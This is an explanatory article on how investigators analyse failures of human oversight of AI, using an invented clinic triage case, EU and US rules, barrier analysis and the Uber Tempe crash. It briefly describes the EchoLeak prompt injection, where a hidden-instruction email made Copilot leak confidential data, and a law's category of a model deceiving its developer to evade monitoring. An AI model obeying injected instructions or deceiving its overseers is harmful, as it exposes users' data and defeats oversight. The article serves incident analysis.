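# How Failures of Human Oversight in Deployed AI Systems Are Investigated

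## What is a failure of human oversight, and what does its analysis try to find?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it and intervene to prevent or limit harm. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Sometimes harm occurs even though somebody had the job of checking. Investigators then try to find out which checks existed, how weak each one was and why. Most of their methods come from aviation, nuclear power and the process industries.

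In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI system to sort messages that patients send through an online form. The system rates each message urgent, same-day or routine, and a doctor approves every rating before it takes effect. One evening a woman of 58 reports nausea, tiredness and an ache in her jaw. These can be signs of a heart attack, but the system rates her message routine. The doctor on duty has 140 ratings to approve before his shift ends, and his screen shows only the rating and a one-line summary that leaves out the jaw ache. He approves the rating within seconds. The patient gets an appointment for the following week but has a heart attack at home two days after sending her message.

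The clinic had other checks. A software filter moved any message with the words "chest pain" to the urgent list, but she had not used those words. The clinic's plan called for a nurse to read the waiting list every morning and phone anyone who seemed to be in the wrong place, but that job had been vacant since the spring. Once a month, the medical director looked at totals for how many messages got each rating and how often doctors changed a rating.

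### Basic terms

An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The patient's heart attack makes this case an incident, because prompt treatment might have averted it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. This case would have been a near miss if the patient's daughter had grown worried and driven her to hospital that same evening, in time for treatment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they split into two groups over whether near misses count as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm" events. Legal definitions, such as the AI Act's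 "serious incident", are mostly narrower.

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, catch or limit an error. The clinic's plan had four: the word filter, the doctor's approval, the nurse's morning check and the monthly look at totals. All except the word filter were oversight layers, which are safeguards that depend on a person noticing a problem and acting on it. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check the AI system, whatever their title. The clinic's reviewers were the doctor, the absent nurse and the director, each responsible for a different layer.

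A contributing factor is a condition or decision that made the incident more likely or its harm worse. The long queue, the clipped summary and the empty post were all contributing factors. Some contributing factors are also latent conditions, which are weaknesses that existed before the incident but had not yet shown their effect. For example, the summary may have dropped symptoms for months without hurting anybody, because most of what it dropped did not matter. If the queue was long only because a colleague had called in sick that afternoon, it was a contributing factor but not a latent condition.

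The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea of latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model, which underlies many of the methods in this field. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared a system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the error. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as the doctor's hasty approval, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Reason argued that nearly all adverse events combine the two, and that an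 organisation can find and repair latent conditions before anyone is harmed. The model became so common that one safety expert saw six conference speakers in a row present it, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that failure is random.

### In, on and over the loop

The clinic's three review roles involve different kinds of oversight. The doctor is in the loop: no rating takes effect until he approves it. A nurse would have been on the loop, watching the process run without her and stepping in where needed, but the clinic had none. The director is over the loop and sees only totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the tradeoffs of each position. Approving every decision is the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy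 load. Watching from on the loop keeps the process fast but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing totals works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late.

An investigator can tell the first two positions apart by asking what happens when the reviewer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as on the loop if the process produces its decision by default and the person can intervene to prevent, change or override it. If the clinic's doctor had stayed at home, no ratings would have gone out and somebody would have complained within the hour. The nurse's post could have stood empty for months with no visible effect, because the ratings went out regardless. Since vacancies on the loop are so easy to overlook, an investigator has to look for them deliberately.

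Labels for human oversight are a poor guide because their use varies. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same role in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". Even "oversight" has no settled meaning. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word for governance and review after the fact, and call real-time intervention "control". They also warn that having a person approve predetermined outputs can make an automated process look as if it has oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a reviewer who routinely approves every output provides no oversight at all. Investigators therefore learn more from what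 the reviewer did than from the term used in the policy document.

### What has to go right for a check to work

A reviewer prevents harm only if the case reaches them and they notice the error, judge it correctly, have the power to act, and act in time.

| Step | Success in the clinic | A way for it to break |
|---|---|---|
| The case reaches the reviewer, with the facts needed to judge it | The doctor sees the whole message | The summary omits the jaw pain |
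| The reviewer notices the error | "Routine" strikes him as odd for these symptoms | He is skimming the last of 140 ratings |
| The reviewer judges it correctly | He thinks of a heart attack | He puts the ache down to a bad tooth |
| The reviewer has the power to act | He can change the rating himself | Each change needs a senior colleague, who has gone home |
| The reviewer acts in time | The patient gets a call that evening | The message has already waited two days |

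This sequence is close to one from a 2025 research seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) name three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information is available, the reviewer detects it, and the reviewer interprets it correctly. They add two for intervention: the reviewer is able to act, and a workable intervention exists. That last precondition covers the effort, cost and risk of stepping in, as well as the time.

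A check can be much weaker than any of its steps, because every step has to succeed. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones have, the whole check catches 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the errors.

The clinic's check failed at the first step, because the jaw pain never reached the doctor's screen. Saying that he missed the warning sign would wrongly place the failure at the second step. The incident gives no evidence on whether he would have recognised the symptom had he seen it, and a course on the signs of a heart attack would not fix that fault. If the summary had included the jaw pain and he had still clicked past it, the investigator would have to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without the scrutiny one would otherwise apply.

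Other layers of oversight go through the same steps with different material. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, such as developers watching for a gradual decline in performance, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The clinic's director had a systemic role. However closely the director studied the monthly totals, they would not have revealed this patient, because a message wrongly rated as routine adds one to the count of routine cases just as a correctly rated one does.

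### The four conditions of effective oversight

The steps describe how one case passes through a check, and a second set of ideas describes the reviewer's position across shifts. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a Dagstuhl seminar report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that effective oversight depends on four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. They take these conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues define each one.

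Epistemic access means knowing enough for the task about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. The clinic's doctor did not know enough in this patient's case.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking an action that the reviewer's workplace disregards by default. An unattractive option still counts, such as stopping a machine when that would halt a whole production line.

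Self-control is the reviewer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Sterz and colleagues give overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles as an example of work that can be this dull.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Ill will can undermine these intentions, but so can an employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the report, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper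 review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

All four are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power. This is reasonable in a definition, but it leaves the investigator to decide how much would have been enough in each case.

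### Three outcomes that look alike

From the outside, "a person should have caught it" fits three quite different situations.

In one kind of failure, no oversight existed, as when the nurse's check appeared only in a plan. Sometimes the absence is deliberate. The PDPC describes how Grab, a ride-hailing company, left people out of its trip allocation because the system makes over 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor one rarely endangers anyone. The investigator then examines whether leaving out a reviewer was a sound decision.

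In another case, oversight existed but failed, as the doctor's approval did. The investigator looks for which step failed and why.

Sometimes oversight works but could not have prevented the harm. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may review a case, see the mistake and release the suspect, but by then the person has already been arrested. Improving the reviewer's performance would not prevent the arrest. The check would have to come earlier, or the system would have to make fewer mistakes.

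Nominal oversight, in which a person is formally in charge of checking but lacks the practical means to do it, falls between the first two. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the authority to override the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Officially, this was oversight that failed, but for advisers whose managers had forbidden overrides, it was closer to oversight that never existed, and telling them to be more careful would change little.

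### What the analyst does, and how it differs from blame

The analyst lists the safeguards, scores how weak each one was, and explains the weakness. The clinic had four safeguards. To score them, the analyst might ask how many patients with heart trouble describe it without the words "chest pain", or how many errors a doctor catches at 140 approvals a shift. To explain the weaknesses, the analyst looks beyond the evening in question to whoever designed the summary, chose the filter's vocabulary and left the nurse's post unfilled. The analyst's starting assumptions matter at each stage because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out, the model of how accidents happen shapes the procedure and therefore the results.

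An inquiry into blame would more likely stop at the doctor. Reason objected to stopping at the person because the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors in different people, and such an inquiry leaves those circumstances in place. He also saw the appeal of blaming an individual, which is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and suits managers who want to separate one person's act from the institution's responsibility. In aviation maintenance, he noted, assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements often lie outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks organisations to respond to failures with systemic reviews and an analysis of root causes. It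 adds that oversight cannot replace sound design, and that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use. An analysis of the clinic that dealt only with its reviewers would leave out the AI system's wrong rating.

A reviewer can still be at fault. Reason accepted that some unsafe acts are egregious and wanted organisations to agree on where to draw the line. Sterz and colleagues offer one way to draw it. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are three of the four conditions of effective oversight, so the analyst's findings also bear on blame. The case against the doctor is weak if he had no way to see the full message, because he then lacked epistemic access. It is stronger if he could have opened the message with one click and had time to do so. Sterz and colleagues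 caution against reading their definition as a legal one, and an employer or a court may need a verdict that the analyst does not. A verdict on the doctor would not change the one-line summaries that the next doctor on the evening shift will work from.

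## What records does an investigation need, and who must supply them?

To explain why the clinic's doctor approved a wrong rating, an investigator must reconstruct what both the AI system and the doctor did. The system's records show what it received, what it produced and which version was running. Records of the review show what the doctor could see, how much time he had and what he could do about a rating he doubted. Published proposals describe the system's records in far more detail than those of the review, and an investigator who relies on these proposals alone may learn very little about the reviewer.

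### What the reviewer could see and do

The approval log, where an investigation would naturally start, may not show whether a doctor reviewed a message before approving it. Suppose the clinic's log has one line per message, with the rating, the doctor's name and the word "approved". For message 96, the doctor opened the patient's full text, checked her medication and agreed that she could wait. For message 97, he pressed the button without reading anything. The two lines look the same because the software records only that he pressed the button.

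Timestamps help a little. If the log shows 140 approvals in 35 minutes, the doctor spent an average of 15 seconds on each, too little time to read a long message and look something up. Timing is weaker evidence about a single case, because a repeat prescription request may need only two seconds, and a message may have stayed open for four minutes while he took a phone call. A record of whether he opened the full message or the patient's notes is more useful, although opening them doesn't prove he read them.

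To interpret how often a reviewer overrode a system, investigators need to know how often the system was wrong. A doctor who changes 3 of a system's 3,000 ratings may have an excellent system or may be approving ratings without checking them. If a colleague re-rates a random sample and finds that the system gets 2% wrong, the 3,000 ratings contained about 60 errors, and the doctor corrected at most 5% of them.

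The investigator also needs a record of what the doctor saw on the screen. The patient's original message isn't enough, because the doctor was looking at a summary of it. If a language model writes the summaries, running it again may produce a different one that does mention the jaw ache, so the clinic has to store the text it displayed. The clinic also has to record the version of the interface, so that the investigator can check whether the full message was one click away and whether "routine" was already selected when the page opened.

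Much of the remaining evidence is in ordinary office files. The four conditions of effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out are a convenient guide to it. Training records help to establish epistemic access by showing whether anyone had told the doctor which messages the system tends to get wrong. User permissions and approval paths help show his causal power, including whether he could change a rating alone or needed a colleague's signature. Records of past escalations are also relevant to causal power, especially if doctors had complained about the summaries and nobody had replied. Staff rotas and hours worked are relevant to self-control, and written instructions and targets help show what the clinic encouraged him to care about. The nurse's empty post would appear only in the staffing records.

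In their guidelines for monitoring AI systems after release, Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations to keep documentation of their safeguards, oversight structures and escalation pathways, and to record changes as they happen. They also call for logs in a format that reveals tampering, which matters when the organisation keeping the log may be at fault.

### What the AI system did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the fullest list of system records. The list is for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems, but parts of it suit simpler systems such as the clinic's. Its table has 18 entries in three categories and marks which kinds of cause each entry can help identify. The paper also separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks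 for it.

| Category | What it contains | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts (the developer's standing instructions), user prompts, outside information, reasoning traces, responses and actions, logs from the surrounding software, and metadata | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
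| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs, system artifacts such as code, configuration, and access to the model | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Details of training, components, evaluations and risk measures; a change log for each version; secure access for reconstruction |
| Tool information | Each tool's identity and version, functions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | What the tool is, what it lets the agent do, and what it collects about the user | What the agent did or tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

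Knowing the exact version lets investigators group incidents from the same system and try to reproduce the fault. Change logs can show whether a recent update introduced the fault. In the clinic, they might show that the vendor had shortened the summaries in March. Reconstructing an incident can require the same model in the same software environment. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access for serious cases, for example on the developers' premises.

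Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task before answering, can reveal a false assumption or an undesirable plan. Ezell and colleagues warn that these traces do not always reflect how the model reached its output. An investigator who finds a possible cause in a trace should therefore look for other evidence of it.

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what investigators cannot learn when these records stay private. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the logs and reasoning traces to find out, and the change logs to judge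 whether the fix was adequate.

None of the 18 entries in the table describes a human reviewer. The timestamps might show how quickly somebody approved an action, and the logs might contain the text that person relied on. But the table has no entry for the reviewer's screen, workload, training or authority to intervene. This hardly matters for EchoLeak, because the attack worked without any action by the user. In the clinic case, a complete set of these records could establish that the summary left out the jaw ache without showing the conditions the doctor was working under that evening.

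### Who has to hand the records over

No one party holds all of these records. The clinic's vendor has the model's logs, the clinic has the rota, and the patient knows what she wrote and when her symptoms began. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how older industries collect information that is scattered in this way. For collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States, most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. People's reports are still needed when detection is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

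In the European Union, the main rule on oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
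- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

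The company that supplies an AI system (the provider) must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer). An investigator can therefore ask the provider which measures it chose and the deployer whether it carried them out. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Training files and user permissions would help show whether they did. Article 14 itself does not require anyone to record what a reviewer's screen displayed or how long a decision took.

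These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Investigators will therefore encounter systems for years that Article 14 does not cover.

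*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

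The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the clinic's case, this would stop the vendor from replacing the summary software without first telling the authorities, but it does not oblige the clinic to keep its old rotas and instructions. The rule might not cover the case at all, because for AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 applies only to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a heart attack after a wrong rating would not normally involve such a breach.

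Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. However, the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that any provider must report under Article 73 before December 2027. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, noted in late July 2026 that the final version had not appeared.

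The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over evidence. The office can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and question staff. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems within very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A clinic that buys its software from a vendor would remain under national supervision.

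Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can meet it. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft, which committed signatories to report the chain of events behind an incident and to analyse its root causes, describing as far as possible the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. This wording covers why the model produced a harmful output but does not mention why a reviewer let it through. The Commission published the finished Code in July 2025 and a reporting template that November. The template follows the Code's Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

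The American state laws deal with rarer events. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the definition covers four kinds of event:

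- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law covers some failures of oversight before they cause harm, since it makes deception of this kind reportable on its own. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition, though an earlier version set much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. Neither law would apply to the clinic's incident, which involved one patient and no catastrophic risk.

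Companies listed in the United States also make disclosures to investors in their securities filings, but an investigator should expect little from these filings. A study that looked for 307 AI incidents in them found that companies had disclosed seven, or about 2%. A company may leave out an incident that is too small to matter to investors, so the low figure does not prove concealment.

### How reporting forms ask about causes

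A report's content depends partly on the questions in the form. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's template with frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Commission first asks open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD asks for more at the outset. Reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. CSET also collects causal information from the start and wants more technical documents, including datasheets and model cards, which summarise a model's characteristics.

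Either approach could mislead in the clinic's case. An employee answering the Commission's first question might write that the system rated an urgent message as routine, which is correct but leaves out the doctor. The OECD's categories do bring people into the report, but someone filling in the form the morning after the heart attack might well tick "human error" or "overreliance" before anybody had checked whether the jaw ache had appeared on the screen. The Commission's slower approach avoids choosing a label too early, but it works only if a proper investigation follows. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may otherwise produce uninformative reports.

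Their template has reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It lists "user behaviour", "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps" among the possible contributing factors. It has no separate field for the reviewer, so a reporter would have to describe the doctor's queue and his clipped summary in the free text.

### Privacy and retention

The records that explain an oversight failure are often the most sensitive ones. Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to collect only what they need to detect and document incidents, and to avoid health data unless it is essential. It is essential when investigating a medical summary that left out a symptom, because a log with the symptoms removed would not show the omission. Replacing names with codes offers some protection, but attackers can sometimes still identify people. If a clinic also records its reviewing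 doctors, filming their screens and timing every decision, managers may use the records to push them to work faster, which would weaken the oversight the records were meant to document.

Deleted records can make an investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored no data by default. Thirty days would probably have been enough for the clinic, where the harm appeared within two days, but it would be far too short for a wrongly refused loan that the applicant disputes six months later. The AI Office can order a company to preserve evidence, but such an order does not recover data the company has already deleted.

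Ezell and colleagues propose storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer when an incident needs further investigation. The initial period would itself be longer where harm is more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. Public reports would contain redacted material, and only investigators would see the rest. This compromise is sensible if the initial period reflects how long the harm takes to come to light. The same approach could cover records of what the reviewer saw and did, with only a modest loss of privacy. If the clinic kept the displayed summary, the interface version and a note of whether the doctor opened the full message, an investigator could recreate most of what he saw without video of him at work.

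The doctor's own account is harder to get. Only he can say whether he read the summary or had stopped reading by message 90, and he may not tell investigators if he expects a penalty. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines deters people from reporting. They suggest a separate system for each. American aviation already has voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff, and a reviewer of an AI system could use a similar channel to describe what the job is like at the end of a shift.

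## How do investigators identify the safeguards that should have caught the error?

Once investigators have the records, they put the events in order and look for every point where something could have stopped the error. The usual method is barrier analysis, which comes from nuclear and industrial safety. Engineers in those fields call a safeguard a "barrier". The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, publishes detailed instructions for the method.

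### From a timeline to a list of safeguards

Investigators begin with a timeline. DOE's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012) lays it out in three columns: the time, what happened, and the questions the team still has to answer. Investigators collect people's accounts first, because this evidence degrades fastest. They then check the accounts against documents and interview people again until their findings stop changing. In the clinic, one row might record when the doctor approved the rating, with the question "Was the jaw ache on his screen?" beside it.

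The handbook advises investigators to find out how people actually do the work before reading any procedure. An investigator who reads the clinic's policy first will expect the doctor to open every message and will see a lapse when he doesn't. Watching a colleague work through 140 ratings beforehand may show the investigator that nobody opens every message.

The next step is to name the hazard and whatever it threatened, which analysts call the target. An example in DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024) concerns a pipefitter whose jackhammer struck a 13,200-volt cable. The cable was the hazard and the pipefitter the target. Three safeguards should have come between them:

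- Engineering drawings should have shown the cable, but the crew had only preliminary ones.
- An excavation permit would have given the crew a chance to discover the cable, but neither the pipefitters nor the planner knew that indoor digging needed one.
- Protective equipment could have shielded the pipefitter, but the job plan did not call for any.

For each safeguard, the analyst records how it performed, why it failed and how its failure affected the incident. When the incident involves an AI system, the hazard is often a wrong output, and the target is the person affected by that output.

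Investigators map the work and mark each step where something could release the hazard. For each of these steps, they list the safeguards that people actually use. They then use procedures and risk assessments to list the safeguards that management believed were in place, and compare the two lists. The comparison would show that the nurse's morning check existed only on paper, and that a receptionist who happens to read the patients' messages over lunch was an undocumented safeguard.

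Both lists can miss a safeguard that somebody removed long before the incident. Change analysis, another technique in DOE's standard, helps find it. The analyst compares the incident with an occasion when the same work went well and asks what differed in the equipment, timing, place, people and management.

According to the standard, barrier analysis is most useful for structured processes, in which designers placed each safeguard deliberately and defined what it should prevent. Human oversight of AI is often less structured. A policy may require a doctor to "review" each rating without specifying which errors to look for, so the analyst must determine what the review was meant to catch before deciding whether it failed.

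### The state of each safeguard

The analyst then marks the state that each safeguard was in when it was needed. Five labels cover most cases:

- **Absent:** nobody provided the safeguard, or somebody had removed it. The nurse's check was absent.
- **Switched off:** the safeguard existed, but somebody had disabled it. The clinic's word filter would have been in this state if staff had turned it off for flagging too many harmless messages.
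- **Present but not triggered:** the safeguard was in place, but nothing set it off. The word filter was waiting for "chest pain", and the patient never used those words.
- **Triggered but ignored:** the safeguard gave its signal and the person did not act on it, as when a doctor clicks away a warning.
- **Too late:** the safeguard would have worked, but only after the chance to prevent the harm had passed. The patient's appointment the following week might have revealed her heart trouble, but she had the heart attack first.

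The doctor's approval is harder to label, because he did carry out the check. Nothing on his screen gave him cause for doubt, so his approval belongs with the word filter under "present but not triggered". Investigators use the labels to decide what to ask next. They ask who decided to do without an absent safeguard, and what would have set off one that was not triggered. They score how weak each safeguard was in a separate step.

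### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram arranges safeguards around a single event. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis* (2024), a guide from England's National Health Service, lists the diagram's parts as a hazard, the threats, the safeguards, one "top event" and its consequences. The top event, in the center, is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. The threats that could cause it are on the left, with the safeguards meant to prevent it. The consequences are on the right, with the safeguards meant to limit the harm.

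For the clinic, the top event could be an urgent message leaving the doctor's queue with a "routine" rating. One cause on the left is a patient describing her symptoms in unusual words, and the safeguards between that cause and the top event are the word filter and the doctor's approval. On the right is the untreated heart attack, and the only safeguard before it is the nurse's check. Because the nurse's post was empty, the clinic had no safeguard on that side to protect a patient after the doctor made a mistake.

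The layout of a bow-tie diagram depends on which event the analyst puts in the middle, called the top event. If the top event is the AI system producing the wrong rating, the doctor's approval moves to the right, because it limits the damage from an error that has already happened. The top event can also be the reviewer's lapse. Researchers have published a bow-tie analysis of automation bias in clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians about patients. A diagram of this kind for the clinic would list the long queue and the clipped summary among the causes of the lapse, and a limit on approvals per shift among the preventive safeguards.

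Bow-tie diagrams can make a system look safer than it is, because two safeguards on one line may share a weakness. If the nurse had worked from the same one-line summaries as the doctor, she would have missed the jaw ache too, and the diagram would still have shown two checks. DOE's handbook therefore tells analysts to record whether safeguards are independent, meaning that if one fails, the others still work.

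### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was "on the loop", meaning the car kept driving unless she intervened.

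The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash almost to the hundredth of a second. Its account shows how many safeguards an investigation can find around one reviewer. Researchers have since used the crash to compare eight methods of causal analysis. The timeline below is from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

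| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the system reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
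| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system predicts a collision, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
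| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

### The safeguards in the car

The perception software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine which way she was moving. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

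Uber deliberately built in the delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate, the system waited one second. In that time it could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but the system did not sound an alert when the second began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

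Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting commands to the brakes. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would have priority. When testing resumed that December, Volvo's safeguards stayed on.

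The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had logged no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's data showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Investigators also ruled out some other explanations, since she had completed her training and had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and they found no evidence that she was tired.

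### The safeguards around the operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching.

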